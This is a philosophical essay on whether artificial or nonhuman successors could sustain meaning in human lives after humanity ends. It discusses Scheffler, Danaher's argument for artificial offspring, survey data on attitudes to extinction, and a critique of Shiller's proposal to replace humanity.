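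We may well care whether there are persons after us, but this can't be all we care about. If it were, none of the differences between these futures would matter to our confidence as long as the machines were persons, which is hard to believe. A violinist, for example, would surely find more point in practising if her successors were going to play the violin.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether we should prefer humans who have abandoned everything we value or machines that have kept it. The answer depends on whether we care more about human beings or about shared values. Scheffler thinks we want humanity to survive even if its values change in some unwelcome ways, but he is describing ordinary cultural drift rather than a complete break, so his remarks don't settle the matter. Johnston's example of descendants who do nothing but watch reality shows suggests that a complete break would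 leave many people with little to hope for, even if the species survived.

Preferring humans who share our values to machines that share them might not show attachment to the species. The humans are also our descendants, with bodies and families like ours, and we might prefer them only for those reasons. Kauppinen's Reset Event allows a cleaner comparison because its later human societies have no link to ours. We could compare them with a new nonhuman species that did equally well and also had no link to us. If neither prospect mattered to us, we probably value human successors for their link with us. If we still preferred the human societies, that would be some evidence that we care about the species itself.

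Scheffler remarks that much would depend on how the newcomers' history was related to ours, which suggests that the newcomers' links to us matter. On his view, humans who share our values would be best, and machines that humans had made and taught would probably console us more than unrelated persons with the same values. It isn't clear where he would rank humans who shared none of our values.

### What we are attached to

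In the 2018 book, Scheffler gives beneficence a role, but he thinks some of our strongest reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue come from what we already value. Whether these reasons extend to nonhuman successors depends on what we are attached to.

Conservatism about value links present attachments to the future. Scheffler worked out this part of the argument in lectures at Oxford in 2015, drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose we have something worth 5 units of value. We could keep it and add something else worth 5, or destroy it and replace it with something worth 10. We end up with 10 either way, so Cohen says a utilitarian would be indifferent. Cohen would keep the original, and he thinks everyone sane has this bias to some degree.

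Scheffler defends the bias by pointing to what valuing something involves. If I value a rug that has been in my family for generations, I have reasons to look after it that I don't have for other antique rugs, even equally fine ones. These reasons aren't always decisive, and they don't rule out making new rugs. He also denies that they are an irrational preference for the status quo. He can't see what the alternative would be, since nobody can be as attached to friends she hasn't made yet as she is to the friends she has.

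A conservative in this sense would object to ending humanity to make room for better minds. But in the footnote, humanity is dying out anyway and nobody has traded it for the newcomers, so conservatism gives us no reason to resent them. It does explain why their arrival would not make up for the loss of humanity, even if they were wiser and happier than we are, just as a better rug would not make up for losing mine.

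Scheffler holds that valuing something involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that we can't be acquainted with what has never existed. So on his view we care about our distant descendants only indirectly, because we value things that exist now, such as humanity, science and friendship, that can continue only if there are later people. Nonhuman successors would have to matter to us in the same way, by sustaining something we already value.

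### Which of the four reasons carry over

*Love* is the hardest of Scheffler's four reasons to extend to nonhuman successors, because its object is humanity. When a friend dies, we don't transfer our love to a stranger who resembles him. Someone who loves humanity might come to love its successors too, but that would be a new love, and it wouldn't make the loss of humanity any less sad. If Finneron-Burns is right that "humanity" can refer to certain capacities and achievements, however, the successors might count as part of humanity, and the original love could continue.

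In his Oxford lectures, Scheffler says that human beings are a creative species, so anyone who wants humanity to have a future wants its open-ended and unpredictable creative history to continue. An enthusiast for artificial minds might reply that making new kinds of persons would be the boldest part of that history. But it would also be humanity's last contribution, and the history would end there unless we counted what the machines went on to create as part of it. Scheffler himself writes about a chain of *human* generations.

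*Interest* carries over more easily, but only for some activities. Often our work needs successors only to use or continue it, and nonhumans could do that. Machines could extend a mathematician's proof. They could also read novels, although a novelist might doubt whether a reader with no childhood would understand hers. Work on earthquake-proof buildings would still be useful to any successors who lived in buildings, but much of medicine would be useless to machines. Nonhuman successors could therefore restore the point of some people's work and not others', which may be partly why it is hard to say whether they would restore "our" confidence.

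*Valuation* carries over in part, because successors who sang, joked and had friends would preserve some of what we value. How much carries over again depends on whether we want singing to continue or our own songs to survive. Unrelated persons might have magnificent music of their own, and a conservative about value could be glad of it while still mourning every lost song. Machines that had learned our songs could preserve them.

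*Reciprocity* requires dependence in both directions. Machines made by humans would depend on us for their existence, and perhaps for their education and values. We would depend on them if they could carry on our projects, so reciprocity applies only as far as the reason of interest does. Newcomers who appeared on their own would depend on us for little more than the condition of the planet and whatever we left that they could use.

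So each reason except love gives some support for caring about successors we made and taught, and less for caring about successors who merely turn up. All of this assumes that Scheffler is right to start from attachment. Greaves reaches the opposite view, that we love humanity because we recognise that future generations matter.

Greaves is writing about human generations, but if our concern for future people is at bottom a response to how good their lives would be, as she reads it, then an equally good nonhuman life should count just as much. Her disagreement with Scheffler makes little practical difference as long as the only possible successors are human, since both want humanity to survive and flourish. It would make a large difference to someone deciding how glad to be about nonhuman newcomers.

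### What people say about extinction

Scheffler calls his question empirical, and psychologists have since asked people about human extinction, though without mentioning successors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then tested whether people consider extinction *uniquely* bad, with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

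Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad, since only extinction takes away humanity's future. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, but he expected most people to disagree.

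The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told participants that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

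| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would be lost later. They also gave two of the versions to 71 people who considered reducing the risk of such disasters the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version, and 95% did in the version where the future would be very good.

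The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world, because nobody dies early. It doubled the percentage in the British sample, but the smaller rise among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. Most participants in both countries still thought that going from no sterility to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%. This is evidence against the view that the end of humanity itself is what appals us most. It is weaker evidence against the afterlife conjecture, since participants were judging how bad the outcomes were, not predicting whether they would still care about their work. Sterility on that scale would also make billions of living people miserable.

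Only the version with the very good future included the statement that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if everyone died. Some participants may have been reacting to that loss as well as to the loss of happy lives. The researchers don't discuss how this bears on successor minds, but machines that preserved our knowledge and culture would prevent the first loss without bringing back any human lives. It would therefore be useful to know how much each loss contributed to participants' answers.

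Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Only 7% to 9% of each sample said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The percentages who called extinction bad are somewhat lower than the 78% in the earlier study, perhaps because that study offered only "bad" and "not bad".

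Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons for considering extinction bad: it would destroy all human progress, violate our duty to protect future generations and cause pain to those who died. Nonhuman successors might preserve some of the progress, but they wouldn't spare anyone the pain. It is unclear whether participants would have extended the duty to nonhuman generations. Most also assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe involving great suffering. Participants judged painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad.

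In some of their studies, Coleman and colleagues mentioned advanced AI as a possible cause of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. In the questions they describe in the article, they never mentioned that AI might continue after humans were gone. People who said extinction would be bad may have pictured an Earth with no thinking beings on it, or may not have thought about who would be left.

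Surveys about AI mainly cover the threat it poses to us. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 48% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. In 2021, 69% thought AI might harm future generations, compared with 51% who thought it might harm them personally. The public also showed more moral concern for the treatment of sentient AI than the research team and a group of forecasters had predicted. These results don't show whether people who expect AI to end humanity would regard this as a pure loss or take some comfort in what replaces us, or whether people who want machines treated kindly would also want them as heirs.

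Researchers could adapt Schubert and colleagues' method by keeping the catastrophe that kills everyone and varying who is left: nobody, machines that humans made and taught, or unrelated persons with or without our values. If people judged extinction less bad when the machines remained than when equally happy unrelated persons did, this would suggest that they care about links with us and not only about good lives. To address Scheffler's original question, the researchers would also have to ask participants whether they would carry on with their own work.

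## Artificial offspring as a source of meaning in present lives

Scheffler asked whether nonhuman successors would console us if humanity were dying out anyway. John Danaher, in *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* (2018), argues that we have reason to create such successors deliberately, because the prospect of them would give our lives more meaning. He opens with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which the android Data builds a daughter, Lal. Viewers sympathise with Data because wanting a child makes him seem more human. Danaher thinks we should hope to become more like Data and build artificial offspring of our own.

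Danaher uses *artificial offspring* to mean human-like artificial beings who share much of our outlook and values but are less fragile than we are. They would perceive the world and act in it much as we do. They could begin life as adults, and a close bond with their makers would be welcome but not essential. Beings made by other artificial beings, such as Lal, also count. Danaher adds that Data is a good model only once he has his emotion chip, because a being without emotions may be unable to share our values.

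### The argument in five steps

Danaher sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to maintain whatever gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning.
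5. So we have reason to try to create artificial offspring.

The first step comes from Scheffler, and Danaher warns that readers who don't share the usual reactions to the doomsday and infertility cases are unlikely to be persuaded by the rest of the argument. He also holds that a life becomes more meaningful as it satisfies more of certain conditions, so he doesn't have to claim that a life without successors would be worthless.

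The reason in the second step is prudential, meaning self-regarding. Danaher agrees that what happens to the successors themselves matters, but his argument doesn't rely on this. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues instead from how good the successors' lives would be. A prudential reason also falls well short of a duty. Someone may have good reason to take up the cello because it would enrich her life, but better reason to spend the time looking after her sick father. Danaher likewise allows that competing obligations might outweigh the case for artificial offspring. A post about his paper on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes it as an extended thought experiment.

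Greaves found it somewhat grotesque to treat the fate of future people as a means to feeling better about our own lives. The objection is stronger here, because Danaher's reason is for creating new beings, and we are the ones who benefit. But many parents have children partly because they expect it to enrich their own lives, and they still love their children. The prudential reason is also less selfish than it looks, because successors who continue a woman's research can add meaning to her life only if she already cares about the research.

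### Human-like rather than human

Danaher broadens Scheffler's idea of the collective afterlife to "human-like beings", who need not be human. He argues that people in the infertile world can't simply be mourning their own descendants, so they must miss something that all past and future generations share. He thinks this is a way of living and thinking, with similar values and projects and a willingness to build on existing knowledge and art, and he finds it implausible that it is membership in *Homo sapiens*.

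This last step doesn't follow from the infertile world. The case suggests that we care about people outside our own families, but the people whose absence we regret would all have been human. A woman who volunteers at a school because she cares about every child in the city doesn't need to be related to them to care, but she might not care as much about androids. In his footnote, Scheffler did consider newcomers of another species, and he doubted that they would seem as good to us as humans. Danaher doesn't discuss the footnote. His artificial offspring would have a stronger claim on us than those newcomers, since we would have made them and they would carry on our projects, but he still needs an argument that they would be as good as humans.

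His other change is to treat some collective afterlives as better than others. The better ones continue objectively valuable projects, such as science, art and the relief of suffering, and are less fragile, so accident or decay is less likely to undo what people achieved. Philosophers disagree about whether our lives are less meaningful because everything we do will eventually end. Danaher leaves this open but recommends favouring longer-lasting successors if trying to get them has no apparent downside, since even someone who is fairly sure that meaning doesn't require permanence could be mistaken.

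### Why the artificial route might be better

Danaher argues that artificial offspring would be superior, starting from the view that great meaning in life comes from pursuing the good, the true and the beautiful. We want later generations to continue these pursuits, and human children will do so to some extent. Artificial offspring could have better minds and stronger wills, and they would not tire or lose concentration so easily, so we could be more hopeful that they would succeed.

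Artificial offspring could also leave the earth, which the sun will eventually destroy. Humans need oxygen, water, food and shelter from radiation, depend on other species in ways nobody fully understands, and don't live long enough for the longest voyages. Following the philosopher Dan Weijers, Danaher thinks machines without these limits could carry the human project to other solar systems. He claims only that artificial offspring could last longer than biological ones, so he doesn't have to assume that the universe will last forever.

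It isn't clear how much meaning this extra time would add to lives today. Danaher is sympathetic to Kauppinen's answer to the Ponzi objection, which is that humanity's end has less effect on generations further back from it. If bad news about the distant future has little effect on our lives, good news probably has little effect too. A nurse who already expects thousands of generations to follow her would gain little from learning that their successors will outlast the sun.

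The rest of Danaher's case concerns the ethics of having children. Sexual reproduction raises questions of consent and competence, and women carry most of its burdens. The children may inherit painful disorders or have parents who neglect them. No one would have to gestate artificial offspring, and their makers could leave out hunger, cold and perhaps pain, giving them some internal alarm to warn of damage instead. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Danaher doesn't endorse this view, but he thinks the chance that it is right is another reason to favour beings who would suffer less.

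These advantages would benefit women and the offspring themselves. They don't show that artificial offspring would give our lives more meaning, but they could remove some moral objections to making them if the engineering goes well. In the *Star Trek* episode, Lal dies because of a design fault, and early versions of any new kind of sentient being might suffer in ways their makers hadn't foreseen.

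### Only slightly beyond the human range

Danaher says in a footnote that artificial offspring should have abilities within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, so that they can improve on our projects without becoming so different from us that they no longer care about those projects.

If Kauppinen is right, many of our activities get their point from making a difference to later people. A chemist makes a difference to her successors if her results save them ten years of work, but hardly any if they could have got the same results in an afternoon. More capable heirs can carry on a project better, but they also need our contribution to it less.

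Danaher has elsewhere raised a related worry about people living alongside machines. According to *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a reply to him, he claims that AI could "sever" people from intellectual and moral sources of meaning. The reply argues that the threat is overstated because there is a hard limit to how far AI can intrude on activities through which people transform themselves. For instance, a machine can't become patient on someone's behalf. But learning patience is worthwhile whether or not anyone comes after us, so this limit doesn't protect the kind of meaning that Danaher wants artificial offspring to provide.

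It may also be difficult to keep the heirs near the human range. Danaher hopes they will pursue science tirelessly and live indefinitely, and he counts anything they build as artificial offspring too. Under this description, they could build heirs who are much cleverer than themselves and care about different things.

Making the heirs less fragile also has a drawback. Danaher's example of work that depends on successors is a cure for cancer, which these heirs would not need.

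### Rerunning doomsday

Danaher modifies Scheffler's doomsday scenario to try to show that artificial beings could sustain as much meaning as human ones. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes and values similar to ours, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. Danaher expects you to feel about as much disquiet and despair as in the original case, which he takes to show that we can be equally invested in an afterlife of artificial beings.

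Pity could explain much of this reaction. Most people would be horrified to learn that every elephant was going to die in agony a month after they themselves died, but few think of elephants as heirs. Danaher's version also includes the end of humanity. If the next generation is entirely artificial, there will be no more human children, and someone might despair at this before hearing about the meteor.

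Scheffler turned to the infertile world because the doomsday scenario also involves the deaths of people we love, as Danaher noted in his 2014 essay for the IEET. Yet Danaher spells out only the doomsday scenario when he substitutes artificial beings for future humans.

The infertility case would give a better test. Suppose humanity has become infertile and a composer has lost interest in her work. She might then hear that fertility has returned, or that engineers have learned to make artificial offspring who will love music. Nobody dies early in either case, so pity can't explain her response. If the news about artificial offspring restored her interest as fully as the return of fertility would, that would be good evidence that they were as good heirs for her as human descendants. If it restored only some of her interest, they would be lesser heirs.

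Asking people how dismayed they would be is a poor way to reveal such differences, because both catastrophes may strike them as terrible. Danaher's test makes it plausible that we could care a great deal about artificial beings, but it gives much less support to his claim that they would sustain the same meaning in our lives as our biological descendants.

### Bodies and vulnerability

One objection is that artificial offspring may be unable to share our values. According to theories of embodied cognition, how we think depends heavily on the kinds of bodies we have, so beings who never got ill or hungry might care about very different things. Danaher replies that machines could have bodies and deal with their surroundings much as we do. He also doubts that a biological body is needed to pursue knowledge, art and the relief of suffering. If artificial offspring did lack some of our values,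 he says, they might make up for it with projects that are beyond us.

The first reply is reasonable. The second is plausible for mathematics but less convincing for art, much of which is about birth, desire, illness and growing old. Beings who had experienced none of these might understand a lullaby as a scholar understands the rites of a vanished religion. The last reply shows only that the heirs might achieve something valuable, but to sustain meaning in our lives as Danaher intends, they also have to continue things we value.

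Another objection is that vulnerability is part of what makes anything valuable to us. Scheffler himself argues, later in *Death and the Afterlife*, that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable, and that we may not be able to imagine a life without vulnerability. Danaher answers that his artificial offspring could still suffer accidents, violence or a loss of power. This seems right, but it makes them less robust than he implies when he describes their lives as indefinite. He needs them to face enough danger for courage and caution to make sense, but not so much that they are as fragile as we are.

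### Enhanced humans and the danger to existing ones

Someone who likes the idea of sturdier descendants might prefer improving human beings to building machines. Danaher replies that humans who had overcome our frailties would be so different from natural ones that they would count as artificial offspring. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, but the conclusion no longer favours building machines. Enhanced humans would also be descended from us, which matters to people attached to the chain of human generations.

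He also argues that enhancing humans is riskier than making new beings from scratch, because any new technology has to work with a body that evolved over a very long time and that we don't fully understand. This gives machines an engineering advantage, but it doesn't settle which option is more ethical, because mistakes could also harm a sentient machine.

Danaher also grants that machines cleverer than humans could threaten our existence, but says he is only giving us a reason to consider the project, and that we should proceed carefully. We already have biological offspring, so we can develop artificial offspring gradually alongside them.

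This is a fair defence of his modest conclusion, but the danger also bears on the fourth step, about probability. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and that artificial offspring would survive in half of the cases where it didn't. The chance that humanity or its offspring survives is then 90%. If building them lowered humanity's own chance to 60%, the total would be only 80%, the same as if we had never built them. These numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for machines to be hardier than people. The danger also counts against Danaher's advice to hedge, which assumed that trying for longer-lasting successors had no apparent downside.

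Danaher also considers whether people would treat artificial beings as products rather than equals. He points out that children conceived through fertility treatment have not become an inferior class, and says that moral status should depend on what a being is like now, not on how it came to exist. But even if a being's history doesn't affect its moral status, it may affect whether the being is *our* heir, just as a stranger can have the same rights as my daughter without being part of my family.

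### Behaviour as evidence of feeling

Danaher thinks sentience, the capacity to feel, is probably valuable for future generations to have. But nobody can directly observe what another person feels. We infer it from their behaviour and their similarity to us, and he thinks the same evidence would be enough to treat artificial offspring as sentient. He says we should worry no more about their lacking feelings than about our human descendants being philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who behave exactly like us but experience nothing.

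In a later paper, *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a general version of this standard, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves in roughly the same way as another being that has that status. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Jilles Smids (2020) rejects the theory. He argues that its strongest version relies on inference to the best explanation, meaning that we attribute feelings to a robot because they best explain what it does.

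With a child, we have more evidence than behaviour alone. When a toddler screams after touching a stove, we know that she has a nervous system like ours and that she didn't learn to scream by studying recordings of burned people. Pain is easily the best explanation. The comparison with zombies leaves out this evidence.

A system that learned its behaviour from human writing is a different case, as Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) explains with his Mimicry Argument in *AI and Consciousness*. Viceroy butterflies resemble toxic monarch butterflies because the resemblance deters predators. Once we know this, we can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic too, though other evidence might show that it is. Similarly, a doll that says "hello" gives us no reason to think it means to greet anyone. Early language models learned to produce text that closely resembled ours, so their fluency was weak evidence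 of an inner life. Later models also receive feedback on whether their answers are helpful or correct, which makes them less purely imitative. Schwitzgebel still thinks their training on human text best explains their humanlike output.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar caution to what models report about themselves. Models learn from human texts full of descriptions of feelings, so a model can produce such a description even if it has no connection to the model's own state. On one account, the model is also playing a character. Prompts that provoke anxiety in people raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly reverse the effect. This suggests states that work somewhat like emotions, but we can't tell from this whether anything feels them.

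Models also don't always claim to feel. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports the probability that models assigned to answering "yes" to questions about sentience. For Qwen3-32B, the average was 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about itself. A separate classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, gave 0.98 and 0.07, so it found no sign of a hidden "yes" behind the denials. But training could produce denials as easily as claims, so the denials are weak evidence about whether the model is sentient, too.

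None of this shows that machines feel nothing. Schwitzgebel says his Mimicry Argument only removes a reason for believing that they feel something, and he accepts that it would not apply to a system whose behaviour came mainly from learning to succeed at complex tasks in the world. He also reports that in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70% expected conscious AI by 2100. Henry Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, asks whether increasingly sophisticated behaviour should make us revise our theories of consciousness instead.

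This last point matters for how people would build artificial offspring. If engineers made them talk movingly about grief so that we would accept them as heirs, they would be mimics in Schwitzgebel's sense, and their talk would tell us little about whether they grieved. The more directly engineers designed that talk to reassure us, the less we should trust it. We would have better evidence if artificial offspring came to speak of loss after years of living and working together, without copying us.

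### Heirs who feel nothing

Danaher bases his argument on the actual existence of a collective afterlife, partly because of Scheffler's example of a drug that makes people falsely believe that humanity has a future. Machines that only seemed to feel could be a similar false comfort. If our lives gain meaning from successors who can enjoy things, machines that only seemed to enjoy them would make our lives seem more meaningful without making them so. Danaher says the argument also works if we are reasonably confident that a collective afterlife will exist, but that confidence is less reasonable when the evidence that the machines feel is weaker.

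Unfeeling machines could still do some of an heir's work, such as checking and extending proofs, keeping languages on record and repairing telescopes. Some philosophers think unfinished projects like these give us reasons of their own. Masny, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, discusses Knutzen's suggestion that humanity's extinction would be bad partly because it would leave science unfinished. On this view, the reason would no longer apply if we completed science. If it is enough that *someone or something* completes it, then unfeeling machines might do, and tireless ones might do best. But anyone who wants humanity itself to finish its work would get no comfort from them.

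Other projects need someone to benefit. If the minds that came after us felt nothing, they would have no suffering to relieve and couldn't enjoy a garden. Whether they could benefit from anything depends on how much feeling matters. According to a forum summary of *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that consciousness is probably not especially important morally if the mind is purely physical. This contradicts the mainstream view in animal ethics, and Leonard Dung has written a reply.

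Danaher's remark about Data's emotion chip raises a further difficulty. If a being needs emotions to share our values, machines that felt nothing might act on those values without holding them. For example, they could follow instructions to preserve string quartets without caring whether the quartets survived.

Repeating the doomsday scenario with such machines would also remove the problem of pity. Suppose we knew that they felt nothing and that a meteor would destroy them thirty days after our deaths. There would be no victims to pity, so any dismay we still felt would have to be about what the machines would have preserved or achieved. A mathematician might be very sorry that they would never finish her proof. A comedian would have less to regret, because even if the machines had survived, they could have kept all his jokes and written better ones but would never have found any of them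 funny.

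## The proposal to replace humanity with artificial beings who live better

Danaher wants artificial offspring because they would add meaning to our lives. In his 2017 paper, Shiller argues instead from the good of the offspring themselves. He contends that artificial creatures could live far better than humans do and would make better use of the resources humans now consume, so we should let our own species die out to make room for them.

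### The argument and its limits

Shiller needs five premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we want.
2. We will find it fairly easy to leave out the flaws that make human lives worse.
3. We should make life much better for future generations if we can do it without giving up much ourselves, even when our choice changes who will exist.
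4. The planet's resources are finite, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once we can design such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

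Shiller mostly assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, fall in love and enjoy a beautiful proof. In a footnote he argues that if neurons control what we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, then engineers could build creatures that act just like us. We would then be under considerable pressure to believe that they feel as we do. The doubts about inferring feeling from behaviour apply here as they did to Danaher, but a mistake would be far worse. Humans would still be living alongside Danaher's artificial offspring if the offspring turned out to feel nothing, whereas under Shiller's proposal we would have given the planet to beings with no well-being at all.

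Shiller is confident that we could create artificial beings without our flaws because he thinks those flaws came from evolution and aren't inevitable in a thinking being. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. So we age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly.

Shiller also limits his proposal. Nobody would be forced to take part or to kill themselves. One generation could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children. The argument doesn't support an artificial superintelligence wiping us out, which is the case Torres examines. Shiller says that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but not that it would be wrong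 to carry on as before.

In another footnote he suggests it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would also end the suffering of wild animals. Someone who finds this monstrous may reasonably wonder whether the reasoning about humans has also left something out.

### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller calls his premise about future generations the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which he expects most readers to hold already. Under this principle, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who will exist.

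The last clause is there because of the non-identity problem. Suppose a country keeps burning coal, and a century later its people live in a harsh climate. Under a different energy policy, their ancestors would have met and had children at different times, so these particular people would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, burning the coal hasn't made them worse off, but most of us still think it was wrong.

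Shiller asks why harming the future should be wrong if failing to improve it is fine. He is suspicious of the answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. He thinks that distinction gets much of its appeal from the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it, which is irrelevant to both principles. The difference also can't be that harming the future lowers people's well-being while failing to improve it only doesn't raise it. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't raise or lower any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between a group of people who would be better off and a different group who would be worse off.

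He adds that nearly every large policy will do some harm in the far future along with some good, so if we counted only the harm, we could hardly ever act.

This last argument shows that future benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. A critic could say that burning the coal is wrong because it will leave people struggling, and that we have no comparable duty to replace people who live fairly well with others who would live better. Shiller calls human lives "quite suboptimal", but he doesn't claim they are so bad that nobody should have children.

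### Choosing the best child

Shiller's argument resembles one about ordinary parents. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who writes about reproductive medicine, defends a principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should select, out of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. He meant medical choices between possible human children. Shiller extends the principle to artificial children, arguing that if an artificial child would have a better life than any human child, parents should have the artificial child, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference.

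He admits that Savulescu's principle would support most of his argument. He prefers his own principle because the benefits would continue past the next generation. If artificial creatures could maintain a utopia indefinitely, each new generation would add to the reasons for replacing humanity.

Choosing a child also differs from replacing a species in scale. One couple having an artificial child doesn't endanger humanity, but if every couple does the same, humanity ends. Anyone who thinks humanity's end would be a loss in itself can accept Savulescu's principle for each family and still want an exception when too many families follow it.

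Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, also applies the principle to machines and finds that it would lead to a world without humans. He takes this as a reason to examine the principle more closely, and he considers it too demanding. He argues that parents' own wishes and happiness matter too, and that parents who feel they have sacrificed everything may look after their children badly.

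He also objects that the principle leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a much smaller one with very good lives. This seems unfair to Savulescu, whose principle is about which child to have, not how many. It is a better objection to judging outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being.

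Balistreri prefers a principle of parental responsibility, which he takes from Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock. Under this principle, responsible parents try to give a child a good life, but not necessarily the best life available. Parents could meet this standard by having human children, even if artificial ones would be happier.

If artificial persons were far more capable than humans, they might take most of the interesting jobs and the important positions in government, science and law. Balistreri thinks people would still find their lives worth living, but perhaps not satisfying. Then even a parent who only wanted a child to have a good life might have to choose an artificial child. Balistreri considers letting humans live apart from the machines, in reserves on Earth or settlements on other planets, but worries about what they would lose by giving up the machines' help.

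If Balistreri is right, we can't decide whether to build artificial persons by first comparing how well they and humans would live, because building them could make human lives worse. Shiller could be right that artificial lives would be better by the time anyone had to choose, but partly because the artificial beings had made human lives worse.

### Objections that Shiller answers

Some philosophers think human limitations help make our lives good. A mountaineer would be less proud of reaching the summit if she couldn't have failed. Shiller accepts this, but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to waste money so that paying off their debts will mean more to them. In any case, designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, including a limited lifespan or a tendency to fail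 at romance.

Another objection is that we should improve humans instead. Like Danaher, Shiller replies that it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to work with the bodies we have. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, farmland and space, so the same resources could support more artificial creatures. This second point assumes that artificial minds as rich as ours would need less energy and material than we do, which is a guess about engineering. If they needed more, improving humans would be the better use of the planet.

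Humans might also be worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and pandas are. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and points out that we have been terrible for the diversity of other species. He doubts that it would be fair to create people with worse lives just to add variety. If we did want to preserve the species, he says, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This would leave most resources for artificial creatures, but humanity would not go extinct.

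He recognises that people may treat his argument as a reductio, meaning that the conclusion is so unacceptable that at least one premise must be false. He suggests three ways the argument might fail: we might never be able to create artificial minds, or to know that we had; something about humans might be hard to replace; or we might owe very little to future generations. He finds the doubt about minds reasonable but risky to rely on, since better science might remove it.

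### A worked comparison

Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people who agree that human extinction would be a tragedy don't all agree about why. An example with invented numbers shows how much the reason matters to Shiller's proposal. Suppose the planet's resources can support either 10 billion humans or 20 billion artificial beings in each generation. Each human has a welfare of 5, and each artificial being has a welfare of 8. If we choose replacement, each of the 10 billion humans in the last generation loses 1 unit of welfare.

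| | Humanity continues | Artificial beings replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Population in each later generation | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Welfare of each individual | 5 | 8 |
| Total welfare in each later generation | 50 billion | 160 billion |
| Single loss to the last humans | 0 | 10 billion |

On a *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, whoever has it. Replacement produces an extra 110 billion units of welfare in every later generation, with a one-time loss of 10 billion. The net gain is 100 billion units after one generation and 1,090 billion after ten. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Shiller's premises, at least if the numbers are right.

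Most of the gain comes from the larger number of individuals. If the artificial population were also 10 billion, it would have 80 billion units of welfare, 30 billion more than the humans have. The other 80 billion units of the gain come from the additional 10 billion beings. So the reasoning behind procreative beneficence, which concerns how well a child will live, supports less than a third of the gain.

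The total view would also support replacement in cases where Shiller's thesis would not. Suppose the planet could support 40 billion artificial beings at a welfare of 2. Their total would be 80 billion, compared with 50 billion for humans, although each of them would be worse off than a human. Shiller requires lives significantly better than ours, so he doesn't have to accept this replacement. Owen Clifton raises a similar problem in a paper summarised by Queen's University. He argues that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet we wouldn't think it as important to save humanity for a dystopia as for a utopia.

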